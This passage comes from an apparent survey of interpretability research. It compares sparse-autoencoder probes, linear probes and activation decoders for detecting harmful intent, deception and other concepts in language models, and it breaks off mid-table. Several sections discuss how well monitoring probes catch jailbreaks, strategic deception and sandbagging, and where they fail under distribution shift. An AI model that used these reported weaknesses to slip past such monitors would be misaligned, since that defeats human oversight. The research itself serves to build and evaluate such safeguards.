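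The test used Gemma 2 9B IT, an open chat model from Google. The probes read layer 20, where probing worked most reliably. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a set DeepMind had already released. Taking a latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt generally worked best, but reading only the token that closes the user's message worked about as well. The team suspects the model gathers information about harmful content at that token.

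### Results

| Probe | Data like the training data | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | AUROC 1.0 in training and validation | AUROC about 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Fails to fit the training set | Below the dense probe, though the best latent after fine-tuning sometimes comes close |
| A few SAE latents (2 to 50) | Nearly perfect with about 20 | Clearly worse than the dense probe |
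| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 to 0.002 below the dense probe | 0.048 below, or 0.039 after fine-tuning |

With enough latents, the sparse probes matched the dense probe on familiar data but did worse than it on unfamiliar data, where the team had predicted they would do better. The team got similar results whether it ranked the latents by the gap in their average values, as Kantamneni and colleagues do, or chose them with a regression that drives most weights to zero.

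Smith and colleagues first suspected that they had trained the SAEs on the wrong text. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on its activations on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, not on its own conversations, so they might lack latents for concepts that matter mainly in chat. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data did about as well. The team also tried resetting some latents to learn new concepts and adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data. Neither made a significant difference, which suggests that a lack of relevant text only partly explains the SAEs' weaker performance.

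The reconstruction test in the last row of the table measures the SAE more directly. The team passed each activation through the SAE and trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstruction. This probe can draw on all the latents at once, so sparsity in the probe can't explain its losses. On unfamiliar prompts, its AUROC was 0.048 lower than the dense probe's with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned one. The dense probe puts about one pair of harmful and harmless prompts in a thousand in the wrong order, compared with about one in 20 for the probe using the original SAE and one in 25 for the probe using the fine-tuned SAE. The reconstruction seems to leave out some of the information needed to classify unfamiliar prompts.

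### Four possible explanations

The sparse probes classified new prompts from the familiar sources almost perfectly, so they hadn't simply memorised the training set. They must have relied on patterns that hold in HarmBench and Alpaca but not elsewhere. Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons why this might happen:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have a short list of latents for it.
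- It may be a simple combination of concepts that the SAE has learned badly, with latents that only roughly match them.
- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so that the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has.
- The SAE may represent quirks of the datasets just as clearly as real signs of harm, which gives a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real signs.

The team guesses that several of these explanations are true at once. Missing or badly learned latents would require better SAEs, whereas an inherently spread-out concept would be a more basic problem for the method. The team also considers that "harmful intent" might just be a fuzzy label that depends on the values of whoever wrote the datasets, but the dense probe would then be surprisingly good at transferring.

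The drop in performance after reconstruction supports the idea that the dictionary is missing some directions, but this can't be the whole explanation. On familiar data, reconstruction barely reduces performance, so the dictionary as a whole contains the information needed there. But no single latent can fit even the training set, so harmful intent must be spread over several latents, at least for these SAEs.

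An invented example shows how this can make a sparse probe fail. Suppose an SAE has one latent for weapons, one for drugs and six for weaker signs of bad intent, such as secrecy or a named victim. The eight latents have perpendicular directions of length one, so a dense probe can read each latent's value from the raw activation. In the training data, harmful prompts have a value of 3 for weapons and for drugs and 1 for each weaker sign, while harmless prompts have 0 for all eight.

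A sparse probe with two latents picks weapons and drugs, which have the largest gaps, and adds their values. A dense probe built by difference of means weights every latent by its gap:

$$s_{\text{sparse}} = z_1 + z_2, \qquad s_{\text{dense}} = 3z_1 + 3z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + \dots + z_8$$

Both separate the training data perfectly. Then two new kinds of prompt arrive:

| Invented prompt | Weapons and drugs | Six weaker signs | Sparse score | Dense score |
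|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, harmful | 3 each | 1 each | 6 | 24 |
| Training, harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New, harmful: help with blackmail | 0.5 each | 2 each | 1 | 15 |
| New, harmless: homework on the Opium Wars | 1 each | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The sparse probe scores the homework example as more harmful than the blackmail example, so no threshold can classify both correctly. The dense probe ranks them correctly because it has also learned the weaker signs of harmful intent.

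The same arithmetic can favour the sparse probe. Suppose the six weaker latents track the formatting of the training prompts instead of bad intent. A new harmful prompt without that formatting, with weapons and drugs at 2 each, gets 4 from the sparse probe and 12 from the dense one. A harmless prompt with the formatting, at 2.5 on each of the six, gets 0 from the sparse probe and 15 from the dense one. This time the dense probe makes the mistake, because it scores the harmless prompt higher. The team had expected something like this second case, but the results looked more like the first.

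### The question-mark latent

The SAEs did help the team check the training data. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked at which latents best separated Alpaca from HarmBench and found that one seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions but every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have got many answers right by treating any question as harmless. The team also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting of the two sources uniform before the final tests.

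This cleaning also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned to use the question marks otherwise and done worse on new data. The reported gap therefore understates what the SAEs contributed, though Smith and colleagues don't report how much worse the dense probe would have been. They also think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe.

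The cue was in the data, so the SAE does not have to belong to the model that the probe will monitor. A developer could check a dataset with an existing SAE for a small open model, then train a probe on a larger model that has no SAE.

### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

The team announced that it would deprioritise fundamental SAE research, at least for now. It planned to study other subjects, including model organisms of deception and the differences between models. Smith and colleagues write that the probing results were disheartening but wouldn't have been enough on their own to prompt this decision. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour. The SAE successes that included proper comparisons mostly came from niche or contrived settings. The team still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling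 behaviour, but it suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

In December 2025, the team reviewed its SAE work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and concluded that its prediction about sparse probes "by and large seems to have been false". It also regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, since nobody knew how good a reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose. The team felt it had learned far more from tasks like harmful-intent detection. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

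### Does sparse probing test SAEs?

After the study came out, Nanda debated it on X with Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Nanda said people had hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each concept crisply and break activations down completely. He thought the experiment had tested the hopes for crispness and completeness, and he still saw promise in using SAEs to find unexpected concepts.

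Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the team had really tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. The blackmail example above illustrates his point, because the sparse probe fails even though nothing is wrong with the dictionary.

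The reconstruction result is harder to dismiss this way. The probe in that test wasn't sparse, and it would have performed just as well if the decomposition had been complete. Marks himself accepts poor reconstruction as evidence against SAEs in particular. His objection weakens the claim that the latents aren't crisp much more than the claim that they are incomplete.

Nanda answered that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a tool that doesn't isolate it is less useful, whatever the reason. He would have been happy if SAE probes had come close to the linear probe. He took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". He also said the experiment was only one reason he changed his mind, and that members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give it.

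Marks doesn't consider a linear probe used only as a classifier to be interpretability, because nobody uses any understanding of the direction it finds. He concludes that when such a probe performs best, the task needs interpretability less than people thought. If he is right, the result is as discouraging for language decoders on this task as it is for SAEs.

In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, Marks describes what he would consider a better test. He expects standard machine learning to outperform interpretability wherever developers can easily observe a problem and collect good labels for it. Interpretability has a better chance when they can't get the right data. In an example from his own work, a classifier has to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women. He and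 his colleagues used SAE latents to find and remove what the classifier had learned about gender, without needing any biographies of male nurses. But he reports in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that deleting gendered words from the biographies is a competitive alternative.

By this standard, the question-mark cue was the most suitable part of the task, and the DeepMind team removed it. The team could have left the cue in, ruled out collecting more data and let a person switch off the question-mark latent. It is unknown whether the SAE would then have beaten the linear probe, but the test would have used the SAE's readable labels, which an ordinary probe lacks.

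### The near-perfect score and the missing decoders

The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement. The experiment could therefore show that SAE probes do worse than a linear probe, but not that a better SAE or a language decoder would do noticeably better.

The study tested no language decoders, so it provides no direct evidence about them. The prediction that general decoders will match specialised tools would hold here only if a decoder made almost no mistakes when asked about the user's intent. Even then, the decoder might have succeeded by text inversion, since the answer is usually clear from the prompt.

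A reader who commented on the study also objected that the experiment rewarded the tool that best reproduced a human definition of harmful intent, since the labels came from people. The model may use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that captured that concept exactly would still have scored lower. The reader suggested testing the tools on predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, where the model's own concepts would matter more than the dataset's.

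### Later work on harmful-intent probes

Other researchers have also found a strong signal about harmful requests in activations. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained linear probes on activations from just before the model begins its reply. Across models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the probes predicted harmful responses with an AUROC above 0.9, including on held-out data. But several studies with harder shifts between training and test data have found results far below DeepMind's 0.999.

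In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish one harmful dataset at a time from the harmless Alpaca dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data from the same sources, but those trained on other harmful datasets detected only between 0% and about 30% of HarmBench's requests. The researchers then rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on HarmBench and Alpaca, wrongly flagged 79% of the rewritten HarmBench prompts, but only 2% after they were paraphrased. It had evidently learned how HarmBench requests are worded. Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

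Part of the difference from DeepMind's result may come from the training data. The DeepMind team removed differences in formatting and trained on harmless prompts that contained dangerous text, so its probe couldn't rely on alarming words alone. The measure also matters, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply when all the scores shift downwards on a new dataset, even if the AUROC stays high.

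Thresholds don't explain everything, though. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for four models on only 450 prompts from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. One safe prompt, for example, is a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. On XSTest prompt types held out from training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. On OR-Bench, a different set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the probes fell to 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier got 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They seem to detect the appearance of harm as well as actual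 harm.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of ordinary prompts, harmful requests and other attacks on language models, then repeatedly trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's AUROC dropped from 0.996 under the usual random split to 0.912. The probe caught 91% of AdvBench's requests when that dataset was left out, but only 43% of HarmBench's when HarmBench was left out. Fomin also found that these two datasets lie close together in activation space. DeepMind trained on HarmBench and drew harmful test prompts from AdvBench, so its out-of-distribution set may have differed less from its training data than it seemed, despite the new jailbreaks.

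The ranking of the SAE and linear probes also varied by model in Fomin's results. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that could use all the SAE latents reached only 0.838, well below the linear probe. On Llama-3.3-70B the two were close, with accuracies of 81.2% for the SAE probe and 83.0% for the linear one. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe did better, at 76.2% to the linear probe's 68.3%. The dense probe's advantage in the DeepMind study may therefore depend on the model and its SAE as well as on the task.

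The same experiments bear on DeepMind's suggestion that SAEs represent quirks of the datasets as clearly as real signs of harm. Fomin counted how many of the 50 latents with the largest weights in each SAE probe lost at least half their weight when one dataset was left out of training. There were 14 on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B, though the count depends heavily on the cut-off. This supports the suggestion, but switching off all 22 latents on Gemma raised accuracy on unseen datasets by only 0.7 percentage points.

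## Classification across many concepts

DeepMind's result covers a single concept, harmful intent, on which SAEs may do unusually badly. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, and their results suggest that DeepMind's result is typical. SAE probes beat other methods on some datasets, but adding them to a researcher's usual methods didn't improve classification on average. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

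The datasets range from easy to very hard. The tasks include determining whether a text contains the phrase "living room", whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, and whether one sentence logically follows from another. The probes take the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B as input. The researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and got similar results.

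Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to have an advantage in four harder conditions, but not with plenty of clean data, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No gain from adding SAE probes |
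| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe below logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test prompts altered on 8 datasets, for instance by translation | SAE probe below logistic regression |

### Adding SAE probes to the toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know what a practitioner would gain from SAE probes in addition to the methods she already has. They gave her five: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset she trains all five, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data and measures it on test data. Then she does the same with SAE probes included. If $B$ is the set of ordinary methods and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain is

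$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{pick}(B \cup S)\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{pick}(B)\big)$$

where "pick" means the method with the best validation score. For $\Delta$ to be positive, an SAE probe must be better and the validation data must reveal it.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. When data were scarce or imbalanced, it picked SAE probes more often, for up to 40 datasets, but performance still did not improve meaningfully at any setting. Validation scores predict test scores poorly under label noise and covariate shift, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases.

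Two of the researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier post. They reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of their comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes won on about 40% of datasets. They called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but the post now opens with a note that SAE probes are not.

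*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that the wins on noisy data came from taking the highest test score among the methods. Choosing by validation score did not reliably identify the better method. Suppose two probes both have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each test score comes out 0.02 too high or too low by chance. The higher score will average 0.81, so the second probe seems to add 0.01 even though it adds nothing.

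### Anthropic's biology classifiers

The most encouraging earlier result came from Anthropic in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, and compared SAE latents with raw activations as inputs. When they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling), the latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on synthetic test sets. Raw activations did slightly better on a set labelled "human".

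SAEs had their clearest advantage on a synthetic dataset translated into other languages and encodings, where SAE latents reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The researchers had also trained the SAE on extra biology text, which helped on most of the test sets. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. Anthropic had also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each number across the prompt, which works poorly because a single number rarely represents one concept. When they max-pooled the latents on 60 of their own datasets, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baselines an attention probe, so most of the apparent advantage had come from reading the whole prompt.

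The choice of baseline also matters for other positive results. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers on pooled SAE latents beat classifiers on the last token's activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, points out that their study and Kantamneni's used different latents and classifiers as well as different baselines, so the findings need not contradict each other.

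Bricken and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, did about as well as classifiers trained on latents or raw activations. They suggest this is because shrinkage leaves traces of every latent in the residual. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding the residual closed the gap. This fits DeepMind's finding that reconstruction loses information a probe could use.

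### Pruning latents that don't transfer

Kantamneni and colleagues found the opposite of Anthropic's result on translated text. In the "living room" dataset, a latent labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. It doesn't respond at all to the French phrase. In their earlier post, Kantamneni and Engels attributed this to the SAEs being trained mostly on English text. If they are right, an SAE probe's performance on new languages depends heavily on the SAE's training data, and neither study shows what SAEs in general can do.

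The researchers also tested whether spurious latents caused the poor transfer on three datasets. They had one language model label the top eight latents and another rank them by relevance, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a question-answering dataset. Pruning did not help on the third dataset, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician.

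These gains were small compared with the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data. The language model's ranking of the latents was also unreliable. On the French prompts, the best of the eight "living room" latents was the one it had ranked last, labelled as materials for scientific experiments. Spurious latents seem to explain only a little of the failure, and the relevant latents were too narrow.

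A similar idea worked better for detecting deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used four datasets that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, assembled for its own linear deception probes. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations during role-play and tested them on other kinds of deception. They used principal components (the directions along which the training activations vary most) instead of SAE latents. A language model described the top 100 components and rated how well each would transfer, without seeing the test data.

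A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components reached an AUROC of 0.881 on reports about insider trading, compared with 0.706 for a probe on the full activation. On sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), the improvement was smaller, from 0.606 to 0.662. Readable descriptions can therefore help a probe generalise, even if the directions they describe don't come from an SAE.

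Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared SAE latents with raw activations as inputs to deception probes. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie told by language models. On Gemma-2-27B, the two inputs performed similarly, mostly because both did badly. Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.50 on raw activations and 0.48 on latents, no better than guessing.

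Probes did much better when trained on each test dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. They scored between 0.61 and 0.92 on raw activations and nearly the same on latents, so the SAE had kept most of the signal. The other probes had learned something from the training lies that didn't carry over to the test datasets.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope SAE latents, using 500 labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each label, a language model wrote texts that contained the concept. The test set also included harder negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense. Supervised methods got 144 labelled training examples per concept.

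| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model reading the text | 0.929 |
| Best SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE latent that the label belongs to | 0.695 |

The last row is surprising because the SAE had supplied the concepts. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a fairly good detector for a concept, but it often wasn't the latent with the matching label. They accept that the poor result partly reflects the automatic labelling, which tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Better labels could close much of the gap. However, word counts also reached 0.914, so a good score on this benchmark doesn't require much understanding of the model's internals.

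*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces a method that divides activations into regions instead of using an SAE, and uses labels only to choose the region that best matches each concept. Under similar rules on one AxBench layer, it scored within 0.009 of the linear probe's 0.946, while the best SAE latent had scored 0.911. Choosing from a dictionary built without labels can therefore almost match supervised training, so the lack of supervision alone is a less convincing explanation for the SAE's lower score.

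### Newer SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The newest was the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct each activation several times, first using only the start of its dictionary and then using progressively more of it. This favors learning general concepts early in the dictionary and should reduce feature absorption.

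Matryoshka SAEs seem to learn better latents than other designs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so they could check which ones each SAE had found. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. But no design recovered the features perfectly, and SAE probing was weak here too. Nonlinear concepts can't explain these failures, because the activations were built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis.

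Work from late 2026 on real models also shows limited progress:

- Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, introduced a design that beat earlier SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, when probes could use only a few features. On Kantamneni's benchmark the gains were marginal. They nevertheless write that improved SAEs have answered the earlier objections, which their own results hardly support.
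- *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes four text classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes on full activations were about 86% accurate, compared with about 80% for probes on 20 SAE latents. A modified SAE design made almost no difference.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAE collection for the Gemma 3 models, uses Matryoshka training. On Gemma 3, Fomin's SAE probe beat the linear probe at recognising harmful requests from unseen datasets. The newer SAEs may be better, but Fomin's comparison changed both the language model and the SAE, so either could have made the difference.

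Better probing scores might not mean that an SAE has learned the model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values. With five latents per probe, these SAEs scored within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones. This suggests that sparse probing is a weak test of whether the rest of an SAE's dictionary is meaningful.

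### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A linear probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information either. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this gap with an SAE in September 2026. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a probe that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents in two ways. One ranking used the size of the overlap between the probe's weights $w$ and the latent's direction $d_i$:

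$$c_i = w^\top d_i$$

The other ranking measured how much a small change in each latent would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though just 0.6 would be expected by chance.

To see which latents affect the answer, the researchers removed a set $R$ of them from the activation and let the model continue:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in R} z_i d_i$$

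Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random latents changed 1%. Yet removing the probe-only latents shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Selecting latents by the probe's weights alone would therefore pick ones that affect the probe much more than the model.

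Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of answers, so the model does use something the probe detects. Tiwari and colleagues got almost the same effect by removing 16 latents chosen for both their overlap with the probe and how strongly they were active. The problem was therefore mainly with ranking latents by the probe's weights alone. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False" whatever the right answer was, so they didn't make the model more honest. The study covers one model and one main task, and the size of the gap may differ for others.

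### Concepts nobody thought to label

All of these benchmarks test concepts that someone has already named and labelled. This favours linear probes, because the benchmarks don't measure whether a tool can find concepts that nobody specified in advance. A reader who commented on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that even a perfect SAE might lose on such tests, partly because the researchers used one layer for every task. The model might represent a concept clearly at some other layer, and a linear probe can compensate by combining many weak signals from the layer being tested.

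Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to testing discovery when they used latents to look for faults in the datasets. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to respond to bad grammar but often didn't match the labels. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgment differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority judgment more often than a linear probe did. In another dataset, they used a latent that responded to punctuation to find that AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space.

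The linear probes contained the same clues. Most of the sentences on which the grammar probe most confidently disagreed with the labels were mislabelled. When the researchers ran the AI-text probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they looked for these clues only after finding them with the SAE. Kantamneni and Engels say the SAE made the work considerably easier, and they think the linear method could miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest influence on a probe. They suggest a benchmark that gives people a lot of interpretability work to do in a short time, to measure convenience, which accuracy scores leave out.

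## Generalizing beyond the training data: task-trained probes and general decoders

Linear probes did best in most of the classification tests so far. Developers who have good labels for a concept and expect more data of the same kind have little reason to use anything else. The argument for general decoders is that they may help in situations that nobody trained for. Both tools can generalise to some of these situations, but in different senses.

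One formula describes what both tools do:

$$\hat{y} = f\big(M(x),\,q\big)$$

The model $M$ turns a text $x$ into activations, and the tool $f$ uses them to answer a question $q$. Each kind of out-of-distribution use changes one part of this setup. New inputs change $x$, new questions change $q$, and fine-tuning changes $M$.

A probe can be used only for the question it was trained on. An oracle has to generalize across all three changes.

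Success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with the others, because each depends on something different. On new texts, a probe works as long as its direction still separates positive from negative examples. On new questions, an oracle has to connect the wording to parts of the activation it may never have needed in training. After the model is fine-tuned, both tools work only if its activations mean roughly what they did before. DeepMind's probe for harmful intent scored 0.999 on new jailbreaks, but it can't be used to find out whether the user owns the computer in question. An oracle that answers that question correctly for a short message might fail on a long document.

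### New inputs for a familiar concept

Fomin's test, which leaves out one dataset at a time, measures the first kind of change. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeats it with 29 datasets and several probe designs on Llama-3.1-8B. The best design, an attention probe, averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. At a fixed threshold, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the left-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of probe. On the InjecAgent dataset, the plain linear probe found the largest share of positive examples and a more elaborate design found the smallest.

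A drop like this could mean that the new activations lack the relevant information, or that the probe is using the wrong direction. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines this in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on other tasks did badly, especially with long answers, but probes trained on each new dataset still did well. The activations still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed.

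*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) analyses a way to measure such a change. Let $w$ be the old probe, $w'$ a probe trained on the new data, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the new activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) of the two probes is

$$\mathrm{MCS} = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, w'}{\sqrt{(w^\top \Sigma\, w)(w'^\top \Sigma\, w')}}$$

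An ordinary cosine counts all dimensions equally, although only those in which the data vary affect a probe's scores. Ying and colleagues had found that the old probe's AUROC on new data rises almost in a straight line with the MCS ($R^2 = 0.98$). To explain this, let $s$ be the gap between the old probe's average scores for positive and negative examples in the new data, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the classes are balanced and a good probe could separate the new data well, then

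$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{MCS} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $s=1$ the AUROC is 0.76 and the MCS 0.45, and at $s=2$ they are 0.92 and 0.71. But computing the MCS takes labels from the new data, and a developer who has those could simply retrain the probe. The measure is better at explaining failures than at predicting them.

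Kramár and colleagues point out that long inputs and multi-turn conversations are hard for language models in general, so it is less surprising that probes struggle with them. A decoder that reads the same activations would presumably struggle with them too.

Karvonen and colleagues found that always training on the token in the same position made their oracles brittle, so they varied the position. The oracles worked on activations from layers a third and two-thirds of the way through the model, which were not used in training, but did much worse on the earliest layers. Those layers may contain less of the relevant information, or their activations may differ too much from the training data.

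### New questions for a general decoder

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets held out of training. The questions were about the topic of a news story, the language of a text, whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, whether a headline is about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China, and whether a historical figure is male. The oracle got a single activation from near the end of each text and had to answer yes or no. The researchers used 250 examples from each dataset and asked the oracle three differently worded questions about each example.

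The oracles did better than untrained models, which stayed near chance. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the untrained models' scores partly reflect sensitivity to prompt format. The full oracles also beat decoders trained only on questions about system prompts, as expected, since those decoders had not been trained on classification.

Several of the test questions resemble training questions. The training data included "Am I reading about a male person here?" and the test asks "Is this person a male?" Training also included questions about whether a text mentions London, which is similar to asking whether a headline is about China. The oracle didn't need labels for any of the seven tasks, which is an advantage over a probe, but the results don't show how well it would answer questions about deception or hidden aims.

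Karvonen and colleagues didn't compare the oracles with linear probes on these datasets. The comparison would have been easy, since four of the seven datasets come from the collection on which Kantamneni and colleagues had already trained probes. Without it, the experiment supports the claim that oracles can handle new questions, but not the prediction that they match specialised tools. Training probes on 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled examples per task would show roughly how many labels a probe needs to overtake the oracle.

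### The text-inversion objection

The right answer in all seven tasks depends only on the text $x$ and the question $q$. An oracle could therefore succeed by text inversion alone, and an investigator could get the same answer by showing the text to any language model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show how much of decoders' accuracy text inversion could explain. They used six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from earlier work on decoders. A decoder for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the LatentQA data, used activations to answer an average of 64% of questions correctly. The ordinary model, given only the text and the question, also scored 64%. For Ministral-8B, the decoder scored 61% and the ordinary model 68%.

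The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and gave the reconstructions to ordinary Llama, which again averaged about 64%. A good score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a decoder does more than recover the input text, though this result doesn't prove that the decoders work that way.

To rule out inversion, a test needs a question whose answer depends on $M$. Li and colleagues built such a test, PersonaQA, by fine-tuning a model on biographies of invented people. The test prompt contains only a person's name, and the decoder has to supply a fact such as the person's country or favourite food. Recovering the prompt text gives the decoder only the name, and the decoder was not trained on the biographies.

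A decoder can still guess facts about a person from their name. In the first version of PersonaQA, the facts fit the cultural associations of the names, and the trained decoder named the right country for 72% of people. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, and to zero when they used invented facts. Given activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts, decoders' answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones the model had learned, so the decoders had mostly been guessing from the names.

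### Oracles and probes on PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, with 100 people and 500 biographies and interviews about each. They trained the oracles on the original models and applied them to the fine-tuned copies without further training. On the open models, an untrained decoder scored about 5% and the full oracle about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the full oracle scored 35%, but decoders with narrower training did equally well within the margin of error, so broad training can't explain the higher score. The researchers also used different methods to train the Claude oracle and insert the activations, and Claude may have learned the biographies differently.

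They mention, for comparison, that Li and colleagues got only 25% from linear probes on a related dataset. The three figures come from quite different tests:

| | Open-model oracles | Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle | Linear probe |
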